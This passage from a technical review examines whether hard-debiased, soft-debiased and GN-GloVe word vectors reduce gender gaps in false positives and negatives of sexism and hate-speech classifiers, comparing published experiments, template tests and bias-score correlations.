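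Dixon and colleagues avoided both problems by writing sentences with a blank and filling it with each of about fifty identity terms. "I am a ... person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ..." is toxic, whichever term fills the blank. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference in error rates between two terms must come from how the classifier treats them.

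Park and colleagues adapted the method to gender, using word pairs such as "man" and "woman". They combined templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" with offensive words such as "filthy" and inoffensive ones such as "nice" to make 1,152 sentences, half about men and half about women. With only two groups, FPED is the gap between the groups' false positive rates, and FNED is the gap between their false negative rates.

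### Hard-debiased vectors on their own

The main training set had 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. Its creators found the sexist ones by searching Twitter for terms such as "feminazi", and experts labelled them. Park and colleagues trained three kinds of network on this set. The convolutional network (CNN) detects informative sequences of three to five words. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes a tweet word by word, and the attention GRU processes it in both directions and gives some words more weight than others. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

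| Network | Word2vec vectors | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | ordinary | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| CNN | hard-debiased | 0.902 | 0.627 | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| GRU | ordinary | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU | hard-debiased | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Attention GRU | ordinary | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
| Attention GRU | hard-debiased | 0.885 | 0.656 | 0.291 | 0.330 |

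With ordinary vectors, the CNN flagged harmless sentences about women 26 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men. With debiased vectors, the gap was 34 points. The gaps for the other two networks changed less, growing slightly for false positives and shrinking slightly for false negatives. Park and colleagues do not report how much the ten runs varied, so the small changes may be due to chance. Nothing in the table suggests that hard debiasing alone made the classifiers fairer overall.

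This may be because hard debiasing is designed to keep "man" and "woman" different from each other, and the gendered word is the only difference between the template sentences in a pair. A network that has learned from the tweets to treat "woman" as a sign of sexism can therefore still do so. The word may even be easier to detect after debiasing, if Prost and colleagues are right that neutral words partly mask the gender signal in ordinary vectors.

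Strong debiasing would change the result of this test. A classifier with frozen vectors would receive identical input for "You are a good woman" and "You are a good man", so the gap for such pairs would be zero. Full GN-GloVe vectors should have the same weakness as hard-debiased ones, and deleting the gender coordinate, w(g), might not fully remove that weakness. Park and colleagues tested none of these alternatives.

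A later experiment found a clear benefit from debiased vectors. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), Zhang, Bai and colleagues used the 12,097 tweets they could still download from the same source, generated templates in the same way and trained a different recurrent network. Replacing GloVe with hard-debiased vectors reduced FPED from 0.147 to 0.049 and FNED from 0.204 to 0.099, again averaged over ten runs.

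This result is weaker support for debiasing than it looks. Zhang and colleagues do not state which ordinary vectors their debiased set was made from. If they used the published debiased word2vec vectors, as Park and colleagues did, the comparison also switches from GloVe to word2vec, which could explain part of the improvement. The classifier also became less accurate, with its AUC falling from 0.673 to 0.624 on the templates and from 0.920 to 0.900 on tweets. Park and colleagues compared word2vec with its debiased version, which better isolates the effect of debiasing.

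### Gender swapping and the "90-98%" reduction

Park and colleagues also tried gender swapping, which balances the training labels between male and female words. They took the word pairs from Zhao and colleagues, who had asked crowd workers to rewrite phrases for the opposite gender.

For their third method, transfer, they trained a network on a larger collection of abusive tweets with less gender bias, then replaced its last layer and continued training on the sexist tweets. The table shows FNED followed by FPED.

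| Method | CNN | GRU | Attention GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 / 0.263 | 0.301 / 0.254 | 0.315 / 0.306 |
| Swapping | 0.164 / 0.104 | 0.044 / 0.040 | 0.114 / 0.098 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.157 / 0.096 | 0.006 / 0.027 | 0.067 / 0.059 |
| Transfer | 0.302 / 0.240 | 0.241 / 0.181 | 0.310 / 0.212 |
| Swapping and transfer | 0.163 / 0.122 | 0.141 / 0.095 | 0.185 / 0.065 |
| All three | 0.135 / 0.095 | 0.081 / 0.059 | 0.055 / 0.030 |

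According to the paper's abstract, these methods reduce gender bias "by 90-98%". That figure matches the results for the GRU, where combining swapping with debiased vectors reduced FNED by 98% and FPED by 89%. Swapping alone reduced them by 85% and 84%, while debiased vectors alone reduced FNED by 9% and raised FPED by 6%, so the figure should not be credited to the debiased vectors. The combination also worked best on the GRU, and reduced the CNN's FNED and FPED by only 49% and 63%.

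Debiased vectors did lower both gaps in all three networks when added to swapping, with or without transfer. Zhang and colleagues also found that, with swapping, replacing GloVe with debiased vectors lowered FPED from 0.047 to 0.008 and FNED from 0.050 to 0.013.

A likely reason is that separating "woman" from "man" helps a network fit the original labels, and it can do this with any vectors that differ. Swapping removes that advantage. The remaining gap would then come mostly from the vectors, for example because "woman" lies closer than "man" to some insult, and hard debiasing removes this kind of difference. If so, GN-GloVe might also be more useful with balanced training data than without it.

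Zhang and colleagues point out that swapping can produce nonsense such as "He gives birth" and becomes impractical with many groups. A swapped copy also keeps its original label, although a sexist remark about women may no longer be sexist when it is about men.

Zhang and colleagues proposed weighting the training tweets instead of adding copies. Each tweet receives the weight

weight = share of its label among all tweets / share of its label among tweets with the same gender words

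If 25% of all tweets are sexist but 50% of those containing "woman" are, a sexist tweet with "woman" gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, and a harmless one gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5. After weighting, a quarter of the tweets with "woman" count as sexist, the same as in the whole set. With ordinary GloVe, this weighting reduced FPED from 0.147 to 0.057 and FNED from 0.204 to 0.086, while accuracy on the templates rose slightly, from 0.673 to 0.686. The gaps were about as small as with debiased vectors.

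Gender swapping may reduce bias less on real posts than on templates. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models* (2024), Sobhani and Delany applied a more careful form of swapping to a classifier built on the language model BERT, using about 17,000 sexist, racist and neutral tweets. Between real tweets about men and those about women, the gap in the share of offensive tweets found fell from 9.3 to 7.2 percentage points, and the gap for inoffensive tweets fell from 8.6 to 5.0. When they swapped only tweets they could identify as about a man or a woman, the gaps were 3.9 and 6.0 points. These reductions are much smaller than the 84% and 85% for the GRU, though the classifier and the measure of bias also differ.

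### How much depended on the training tweets

The larger collection that Park and colleagues used for transfer has 60,000 tweets, of which crowd workers marked 18.5% as abusive or hateful. Networks trained on it had almost no gender gap, even with ordinary vectors. The gap was at most 0.037 with word2vec or fastText, and at most 0.045 when the vectors started from random values. Networks trained on the sexist tweets had gaps of 0.254 to 0.365 with word2vec and fastText. Changing the training data therefore made much more difference than debiasing the vectors.

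Park and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the collection's size, balance and systematic sampling, but their experiment cannot separate these causes. The meaning of the labels may also matter, because "You are a stupid man" is labelled abusive in the templates, but a classifier trained to detect sexism might not flag it. Part of the gap in false negatives may therefore reflect the difference between sexism and abuse. This difference would also help explain why, with ordinary pretrained vectors, template AUC was only about 0.63 after training on sexist tweets but at least 0.995 after training on abusive ones. It does not explain the gap in false positives, since "You are a good woman" is neither sexist nor abusive.

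Dixon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that training data matters. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that identity terms such as "gay" would no longer be unusually common in toxic text. FPED fell by 29% and FNED by 16%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce either gap, so the improvement came from the balance of the data, not its size.

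Transfer from the less biased collection lowered the gaps only modestly by itself, and when Park and colleagues added it to swapping, both of the GRU's gaps grew. Transfer mainly improved accuracy, raising the GRU's template AUC from 0.633 to 0.761. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments on three Twitter collections and found that transfer increased the gaps and that no combination of methods was best on every collection.

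### Small gaps from weak classifiers

On the sexist tweets, the GRU with randomly initialised vectors had an FNED of 0.132 and an FPED of 0.136, about half the gaps with word2vec. These smaller gaps don't show that random vectors are fairer, because the network could hardly distinguish abusive sentences from harmless ones. Its AUC on the templates was 0.536, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier that guesses makes about as many errors for women as for men.

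The same network reached an AUC of 0.854 on real tweets, so what it had learned was useful there but did not transfer to the templates. Pretrained vectors supply information about words that are rare or missing in the training tweets. Without them, the network may have had little information about some of the insults in the templates.

This also affects how to rank the methods. The GRU with swapping and debiased vectors had the smallest FNED, 0.006, but its template AUC was only 0.667. The attention GRU with all three methods had slightly larger gaps, 0.055 and 0.030, but a template AUC of 0.912. That makes it the more convincing result on the templates, although its AUC on real tweets dropped from 0.890 to 0.855.

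### Gender-neutral test sentences

*Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany, 2023) added neutral words to the templates, with "sibling" alongside "sister" and "brother", and "they" alongside "she" and "he". This gave 1,002 sentences each for the female, male and neutral groups. Gender-neutral wording was rare in the training tweets, so the researchers rewrote some of them to use it. Their recurrent network used ordinary word2vec vectors.

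They measured false positives without choosing a threshold, using the chance that a harmless sentence about one group scores lower than an abusive sentence about the other groups. After training on about 16,000 sexist, racist and neutral tweets, that chance was 0.58 for female sentences, 0.79 for male ones and 0.81 for neutral ones, so the network was most likely to rate harmless sentences about women as too abusive. After training on a larger version of the abusive-tweets collection, with about 100,000 tweets, all three figures were 0.98 or 0.99. This agrees with the small gaps that Park and colleagues found on that collection.

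Sobhani and colleagues suggest that the neutral words may resemble male ones in the vectors. Ten of the 13 neutral words they checked, including "child" and "parent", leaned towards "he" in word2vec. A simpler explanation is that the network may have learned from the training labels to associate female words with sexism, so neutral and male sentences look alike because neither contains those words. An experiment with debiased vectors could help distinguish between the two explanations, but Sobhani and colleagues did not run one.

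### What template sentences miss

Template sentences are short and explicit, and they do not closely resemble real posts. Sobhani and colleagues' network classified 64% to 73% of them correctly, compared with an average accuracy per class of 81% to 90% on real tweets. Sobhani and Delany found a similar difference with BERT, which scored 68.6% on templates and 82.7% on real tweets after training on the sexist and racist tweets. Because these classifiers are less accurate on templates, a gender gap measured on templates may be a poor guide to how they treat real posts.

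Template tests can also miss bias that shows up on real comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, tested two versions of the toxicity classifier Perspective on the template set and on real comments, 450,000 of which had labels for the groups they mention. They found more bias, and more variation between groups, on the real comments. People also refer to groups in ways that no list of identity terms covers, such as "people who do not believe in any god". The groups with the worst results on the templates were also among the worst on the real comments, so the templates did detect the largest problems.

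Template tests also cannot detect bias involving words they leave out. Garg and colleagues examined a method that replaces words such as "muslim" in the training tweets with more general ones such as "being". On a scale where zero means no excess toxicity, the score for the original words fell from 0.027 to 0, but the score for their replacements rose from 0.002 to 0.016. A test with only the original words would have missed this increase. Similarly, templates built on "man" and "woman" cannot show whether a classifier still reacts to "nurse" or "blonde".

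### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can alter the measured bias considerably. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote five of the toxicity templates in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for instance by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They tested a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. FPED over all identity terms fell 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and FNED rose 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. One template supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences, so the original totals depended mostly on that template.

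They found similar instability for gender in classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 changed the conclusion about which gender scored higher or whether the scores differed. Studies of language models suggest the problem is common but not universal. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), one kind of template revealed gender bias in BERT and another kind did not. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, rewording did not expose any bias that the original template had hidden, though it changed how often one model refused to answer.

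*BiAxisBias* (2026) gives some reason to think that rewording the test sentences changes bias scores more than it changes comparisons, such as the one between ordinary and debiased vectors. Equivalent wordings changed the bias score of all eight language models in that study, but four of the five wordings ranked the models in nearly the same order. Park and colleagues also tested all their vectors and training methods on the same sentences. The large advantage of gender swapping would probably survive a change of wording. The 28% rise in the CNN's FPED with debiased vectors is less certain, because Seshadri and colleagues produced a change of about that size by rewording alone.

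## Debiased vectors in hate-speech classifiers tested on real posts

Only one published experiment appears to have used GN-GloVe in an abuse or hate-speech classifier. The classifier was about as accurate as with ordinary GloVe, but the experiment did not compare errors between men and women. The other experiments on real posts used hard debiasing or a gentler variant called soft debiasing. Debiasing narrowed the gender gap in some and widened it in others, and most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

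### GN-GloVe in a classifier of workplace sexism

Grosz and Conde-Cespedes (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace*, trained classifiers on just over 1,100 statements, 55% of them sexist and the rest neutral or ambiguous. About half came from an existing collection of hateful tweets. The others were quotations about work, press quotations and examples that students and staff submitted. For example, "Women always get more upset than men" is labelled sexist, and "No mountain is high enough for a girl to climb" is not.

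The researchers tested three kinds of starting vectors in a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions, with and without an attention layer. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are sexist, and recall is the share of sexist statements that the network flags.

| Starting vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision, with attention | Recall, with attention | F1, with attention |
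|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GloVe | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without attention, GloVe and GN-GloVe had identical scores. With attention, GN-GloVe was slightly worse on all three scores. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes do not give the size of the test set, but if it was a fifth of the collection, GN-GloVe missed about one more statement and raised about three more false alarms. These are too few extra errors to show that GN-GloVe reduces accuracy.

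The false positive rate follows from these figures if the test set had the same balance as the whole collection:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × 0.55 / 0.45

With attention, this gives about 22% for GloVe and 25% for GN-GloVe, so there is no sign that GN-GloVe made the network less likely to flag harmless statements. Judging fairness would require separate rates for statements about men and about women, which Grosz and Conde-Cespedes do not report. They say that even their best network, which used ordinary GloVe, flagged too many sentences containing "women and men", but they do not say whether GN-GloVe reduced this problem.

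The networks probably learned from Grosz and Conde-Cespedes's data to associate female words with sexism. Many of the original tweets attacked a television contestant called Kat, and the researchers often replaced her name with "she" or "her" to make the statements more general. If those tweets were labelled sexist, this made female pronouns better predictors of the label. The researchers expected the classifier to be more confident about sexism against women than against men, because most of their examples were about women.

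They also do not say whether the GN-GloVe vectors they tested included the gender coordinate, w(g). They describe the vectors as starting values, so training may have changed them. The experiment therefore suggests that GN-GloVe does not lower accuracy much in this task, but it does not show whether GN-GloVe makes the classifier fairer.

### Author bias and target bias

The most detailed test of other debiased vectors on real posts is by Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*. They distinguish two kinds of unfairness. A classifier has author bias if it flags harmless posts by one group more often than those by another. It has target bias if it misses attacks on one group more often than attacks on another.

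Both measures differ from the false positive gap that Park and colleagues found with template sentences. That gap concerned harmless sentences that mention women, whoever wrote them. A writer's gender doesn't determine whether a sentence mentions women, since a man can write "You are a good woman".

There is less reason to expect debiased vectors to affect author bias. The classifier receives only the text, so it can treat male and female authors differently only if they write differently. Hard debiasing changes how words relate to "he" and "she", which may be largely unrelated to those differences in writing. Attacks on women, by contrast, often contain female words, and debiasing changes how those words relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

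Sun and colleagues measured author bias on 83,077 English tweets, of which 37% were hateful and almost exactly half were by women. They measured target bias on a separate collection of 44,671 posts, of which 56% were offensive, with labels for the groups attacked. For each collection, they trained a bidirectional GRU with frozen word vectors on 70% of the posts and kept 15% for testing.

Sun and colleagues list far more posts against women (24,975) than against men (3,615) in the second collection. These are probably counts of annotations rather than posts, because their figure for posts against Black people, 38,880, exceeds the total number of offensive posts, about 25,000. If their statistical tests also treated several annotations of one post as separate posts, the results would look more certain than they are.

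### How soft debiasing works

Hard debiasing removes the whole gender component of every neutral word. Soft debiasing only shrinks it, in exchange for changing the relations between words less. In the version by Bolukbasi and colleagues, a program looks for a matrix T that transforms all word vectors and minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains the vectors of all words, N those of the neutral words, and B the gender direction or directions. The first term is the total squared change in the dot products between word vectors, so minimizing it keeps similar words similar. The second is the remaining overlap between neutral words and gender. λ sets the balance between the two terms. At zero, leaving the vectors unchanged is optimal, and higher values remove more of the gender component. Sun and colleagues used 0.2.

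Suppose "nurse" has a gender component of 0.3 and "she" has one of 0.6. Gender then contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to their dot product. If T halves the gender component of every word, the contribution falls to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, a quarter of what it was. Hard debiasing would reduce it to zero.

GN-GloVe's training involves a similar compromise, but soft debiasing edits finished vectors and has no separate coordinate for gender, so its results do not apply directly to GN-GloVe.

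Sun and colleagues debiased word2vec, fastText and GloVe with both methods. They removed or shrank three gender directions instead of the usual one, except in the soft debiasing of GloVe, where they used one because three gave poor results.

### Errors before and after debiasing

Sun and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the odds of an error for women and men. The odds are the chance that an error occurs divided by the chance that it does not. A coefficient of b means that the odds for women are eᵇ times the odds for men, so zero means equal odds and a positive coefficient means higher odds of an error for women.

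| Error | Vectors | Gap before debiasing | Change after hard debiasing | Change after soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by author | word2vec | −0.020 | +0.128 | +0.008 |
| False positives, by author | fastText | −0.075 | +0.051 | +0.248 |
| False positives, by author | GloVe | 0.046 | −0.0001 | +0.049 |
| False negatives, by target | word2vec | −0.423 | +0.685 | +0.702 |
| False negatives, by target | fastText | 0.256 | +0.419 | −0.105 |
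| False negatives, by target | GloVe | 0.540 | −0.094 | −0.036 |

The table is based on the assumption that the figures for debiased vectors are changes from the original gap. Sun and colleagues do not state whether they are changes or new gaps, but their regression formula and their discussion of word2vec suggest changes. In that discussion, they call the increase in missed attacks on women significant but the resulting gap between women and men insignificant, which makes sense if 0.685 is the change and the new gap is −0.423 + 0.685 = 0.262.

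With ordinary GloVe, the odds of wrongly flagging a harmless tweet were about 5% higher if the author was a woman. Hard debiasing did not change this figure, and soft debiasing raised it to about 10%. The classifier was slightly less likely to miss hateful tweets by women than by men, with a coefficient of −0.035. Hard debiasing changed this coefficient by −0.020 and soft debiasing by +0.044. Sun and colleagues do not report any of these differences as significant.

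The gap by target was much larger. The odds of missing an attack were 1.72 times as high for women as for men with ordinary GloVe, 1.56 times after hard debiasing and 1.65 times after soft debiasing. If the original classifier missed 10% of attacks on men, it would miss about 16% of attacks on women. With the same 10% for men, the figure for women would be about 15% after either method. These reductions are not significant either. (If the published figures were new gaps after all, hard debiasing would have removed the disadvantage for women completely, since the coefficient would have gone from 0.540 to −0.094.)

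The only significant changes for gender were the two increases for word2vec in missed attacks on women, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.042. Sun and colleagues tested 18 changes for gender, including those in false negatives by author, so we would expect about one to fall below 0.05 by chance. Both increases compare a debiased classifier with the same original one, so they are not independent evidence. If the original classifier happened to do unusually well on attacks against women, both changes would look large. Sun and colleagues do not report repeated training runs that could rule this out.

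Debiasing could plausibly cause such an increase by weakening the link between women and profanity. In *Thesis Distillation*, Elsafoury (2023) measured how close words such as "woman" and "girl" are to swear words in 15 sets of static vectors. The score was 0.293 for word2vec and 0.205 for a debiased version, a drop of 30%. A weaker link should make a classifier less likely to flag harmless posts about women, but could also cause it to miss more attacks on them. No one has tested whether this explains the result for word2vec.

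Sun and colleagues say their word2vec result confirms Park and colleagues' finding that debiased word2vec could increase gender bias. Both studies found that debiased word2vec does not reliably help, but they did not find the same harm. The increase that Park and colleagues found in all three of their networks was in false positives. In their GRU, the network closest to the one used here, the gap in false negatives fell slightly.

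Debiasing GloVe vectors slightly lowered the F1 score for offensive posts in the target collection, from 0.887 to 0.874 with hard debiasing and 0.871 with soft debiasing. The score for hateful tweets in the author collection barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.735 and 0.736, respectively.

### Disagreements between text and tables

Two statements in Sun and colleagues' text do not match their tables. One is that hard debiasing lowered false positives for female authors relative to male ones. In the table, this happened only with GloVe, by 0.0001, while the figures for word2vec and fastText rose.

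The text also gives a coefficient of −0.224 for false negatives by female authors with hard-debiased word2vec, but the table gives −0.0224. The first would mean odds about 20% lower, and the second about 2%. The text and table also differ by a factor of ten for soft debiasing, so the decimal point is probably misplaced in the text.

A third disagreement concerns the training data for the GloVe vectors. Sun and colleagues say the vectors were trained on two billion tweets, but the file they link to contains vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text. They probably used the linked file, because their vectors have 300 coordinates and the public GloVe vectors for Twitter have at most 200.

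Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Twitter on four measures of gender bias. The Wikipedia vectors were more biased on all four. On WEAT, a word association test, they scored 0.893, compared with 0.407 for the Twitter vectors. However, Elsafoury found the opposite order for the link between women and swear words, with 0.435 for Wikipedia and 0.679 for Twitter. GloVe vectors trained on tweets could therefore respond differently to debiasing in a hate-speech classifier.

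### Bias scores and missed attacks

Sun and colleagues also examined whether bias scores computed from the vectors predict target bias. For gender, RNSA did. This score measures whether words such as "she" lie closer to positive or to negative words, with zero meaning no leaning either way. In a regression on the target collection, fairer RNSA scores went with fewer missed attacks on women relative to men (a coefficient of −5.25). Two scores for stereotypes were significantly related to target bias for race but not for gender.

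The regression included thousands of posts but only nine sets of vectors, three originals and two debiased versions of each. All posts that go through the same classifier share one RNSA score, so adding posts does little to show how the score relates to errors. The nine sets also come from only three sources. GloVe had the highest RNSA scores in all three versions, from 0.028 to 0.038, but it also differs from word2vec and fastText in its training method and training text. Any of these differences could explain why its classifiers missed more attacks on women.

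Comparing each set of vectors before and after debiasing avoids this problem, but the relation is then less clear. Soft debiasing moved word2vec's score from −0.016 to 0.010. Sun and colleagues highlight this as the largest improvement in RNSA, but it came with the largest relative increase in missed attacks on women. FastText's score hardly changed (0.010, 0.011 and 0.012), while its gap in missed attacks rose after hard debiasing and fell after soft debiasing. Only GloVe fits the expected pattern, with small improvements in both the score and the gap.

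They illustrate the benefit of soft debiasing with posts that the classifier flagged only after debiasing. For example, the score for "Well that's ok-you're a girl" rose from 0.156 to 0.694 with word2vec. But they looked for the posts whose scores had risen most, so these examples do not show how many attacks on women the classifier began to miss after debiasing.

Sun and colleagues conclude that such bias scores are "reliable predictors for target bias but not author bias". They used only one collection of posts for each kind of bias, so the contrast might reflect other differences between the collections, such as the implicit insults common in the target collection. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues have more evidence on whether bias scores predict errors, since they compared scores and errors across hundreds of trained models.

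### Accuracy in English and Turkish

In *The effect of gender bias on hate speech detection* (2022), Şahinuç, Yilmaz and colleagues tested hard-debiased fastText vectors on 20,000 English and 20,000 Turkish tweets about gender. Annotators had labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal. The classifier averaged a tweet's word vectors and applied a linear model to the average.

Turkish pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so the researchers used the Turkish words for "woman" and "man" to find the gender direction instead. They trained and tested on ten different splits of the data and averaged the results.

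| Language | Vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | fastText | 0.706 | 0.718 | 0.712 |
| English | hard-debiased fastText | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.709 |
| Turkish | fastText | 0.650 | 0.663 | 0.655 |
| Turkish | hard-debiased fastText | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.663 |

Debiasing lowered F1 by 0.003 in English and raised it by 0.008 in Turkish. Şahinuç and colleagues suggest that the languages may differ because their gender directions differ. They do not report how much the scores varied between splits, so both changes may be due to chance. They describe the debiased vectors as a fairer starting point for the model, which suggests that training could change them.

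These scores measure accuracy rather than equal treatment, so a classifier could score higher overall while missing more attacks on women, if it improved enough on other tweets. They also barely reflect performance on hateful tweets, because each class is weighted by its size and only 6.6% of the English tweets are hateful. A ten-point drop in the F1 score for that class would lower the overall score by less than one point.

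Sun and colleagues cite the study by Şahinuç and colleagues as evidence that hard-debiased fastText increases gender bias in hate-speech detection. But Şahinuç and colleagues did not measure errors separately for men and women, so their results cannot support that claim.

Şahinuç and colleagues give one example that bears on fairness. Their classifier labelled a report about preparations for a feminist women's strike as hate speech when it used the original Turkish vectors, but as normal when it used debiased vectors. They think the equalise step may have moved words such as "feminist" away from hateful words. Debiasing should correct this kind of false positive, but they chose the example from sentences that only the debiased model classified correctly, so it does not show that such errors became rarer overall.

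### Toxicity in online comments

In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) measured error gaps. They trained word2vec on about 56 million Reddit sentences, debiased the vectors and used them in an LSTM, a recurrent network that classified comments as toxic or not. The comments came from a public competition on unintended bias and were labelled with the groups they mention. The results are averages over five repetitions.

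All the debiased vectors came from hard debiasing, with five ways of choosing what to remove. Cheng and colleagues wanted to reduce gender, racial and religious bias together, so none of the five removes gender alone. With the original vectors, the false positive and false negative differences (FPED and FNED) for gender added up to 1.27.

| What hard debiasing removed | Change in FPED | Change in FNED | Change in total |
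|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race and religion, one after another | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Directions from names of combined groups, such as African American women | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Sum of the separate bias directions | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average of the separate bias directions | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| One direction closest to all the separate ones (their own method) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

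The largest reduction was 0.05, or about 4% of the total. In three cases, the gap in one kind of error fell while the gap in the other rose. The changes for race and religion were just as small, and more of them were increases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the debiased vectors had little influence on bias in the classifier.

Part of the reason may be that the vectors changed only modestly. Cheng and colleagues measured bias partly by the average cosine distance between gendered words and stereotyped words, where 1 counts as fair. This score rose from 0.623 to 0.703 with their method, about a fifth of the way to 1, and fell to 0.598 when they removed the sum of the directions. They also do not state whether the vectors could change while the LSTM was trained. A stricter method with frozen vectors might have had a larger effect.

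The total of 1.27 is also hard to interpret as a gap between men and women. FPED and FNED add up each group's distance from the overall error rate, which includes the many comments that mention neither gender. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of toxic comments overall, 60% of those about men and 62% of those about women. FNED is then 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, although the two genders differ by only two percentage points. Cheng and colleagues write that they calculated the overall rate on the training set. If the group rates came from the test set, the total would also include the usual drop in accuracy on new comments. Debiasing gender cannot remove this drop or the distance from the overall rate that both genders share, so even a method that made the classifier treat men and women alike might barely lower the total.

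Debiasing also had mixed results on real tweets with newer classifiers. In *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park and Cho tested classifiers that used a language model instead of static vectors, comparing tweets containing male words with tweets containing female words. On a collection of sexist tweets, a version of hard debiasing for whole sentences reduced the gap in false-positive rates (FPED) from 1.57 to 1.36 percentage points and the gap in false-negative rates (FNED) from 9.35 to 5.27. On a larger collection of abusive tweets, it reduced FNED from 3.71 to 3.46 but raised FPED from 2.32 to 2.53. INLP, which repeatedly deletes directions that predict gender, raised FPED on the sexist tweets to 24.6 points.

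## Whether bias scores for word vectors predict bias in classifiers

Much research on debiasing relies on the assumption that lowering the vectors' bias score also lowers bias in the systems built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that confirmed this, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for whole sentences. They compared bias scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found no relation that held across tasks, languages and types of vectors. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) found that when the score and the test concerned the same stereotype, the relation was strong in coreference resolution but still almost absent in hate-speech detection. Neither study included GN-GloVe.

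### Making vectors more biased as well as less

Testing the assumption requires vectors with many levels of bias. Debiasing only lowers bias, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also ran their debiasing methods in reverse to raise it, which they call overbiasing. For each altered set of vectors, they computed a WEAT score, trained a system with the vectors frozen, and measured the system's bias. They then calculated the correlation between the WEAT scores and the systems' bias.

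The researchers altered the vectors in two ways. One, dataset balancing, changes the text the vectors are trained on. They deleted either some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to make the vectors less biased, or some that contradict one, such as "She was a talented analyst", to make them more biased. They always removed less than 5% of the text.

Attract-Repel changes word vectors after they have been trained. It pulls some pairs of words together and pushes others apart, while a penalty limits how far the vectors move from their original positions. Debiasing with it moves "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper", and overbiasing does the opposite.

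Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors on Wikipedia for a coreference system and on tweets for hate-speech classifiers in English and Spanish. They tested the English classifier on tweets they had labelled by hand as targeting men, women or neither. They report 10,000 tweets in this test set, but Katô and Miyao, who reused it, count 15,000. Of the tweets, 1,837 target men and 1,594 target women.

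The researchers measured gaps in recall (the share of hateful tweets found) and precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful), each as the figure for men minus the figure for women. Precision also depends on how common hateful tweets are in each group, so a precision gap can arise even if the classifier makes errors at the same rates for both. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. Its precision is 90% in a group where half the tweets are hateful, but only 69% in a group where a fifth are.

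The researchers had to rewrite the WEAT word lists for Spanish because most of the nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "novela", and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The new lists include both forms of each word, such as "científico" and "científica". The researchers also wrote a test for bias against migrants, which compares first names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

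### Results for coreference and hate speech

In coreference resolution, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the system's bias for word2vec vectors, but no significant correlation for fastText vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText is harder to debias because it builds each word's vector partly from word fragments that other words share.

The English hate-speech classifiers showed no overall relation between WEAT and either gap. When the researchers analyzed the two ways of altering vectors separately, the recall gap had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT for Attract-Repel and a moderate negative one for dataset balancing. This pattern held for both types of vectors and was stronger for fastText. The precision gap did not correlate with WEAT for either method.

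Opposite relations like these can cancel out. Suppose the original vectors have a WEAT score of 1.0 and a recall gap of 4 points. Attract-Repel gives a gap of 3 points at a score of 0.5 and 5 points at 1.5, while balancing gives 5 points at 0.5 and 3 points at 1.5. The average gap is 4 points at every score, so the combined data show no correlation, even though the score predicts the gap perfectly within each method.

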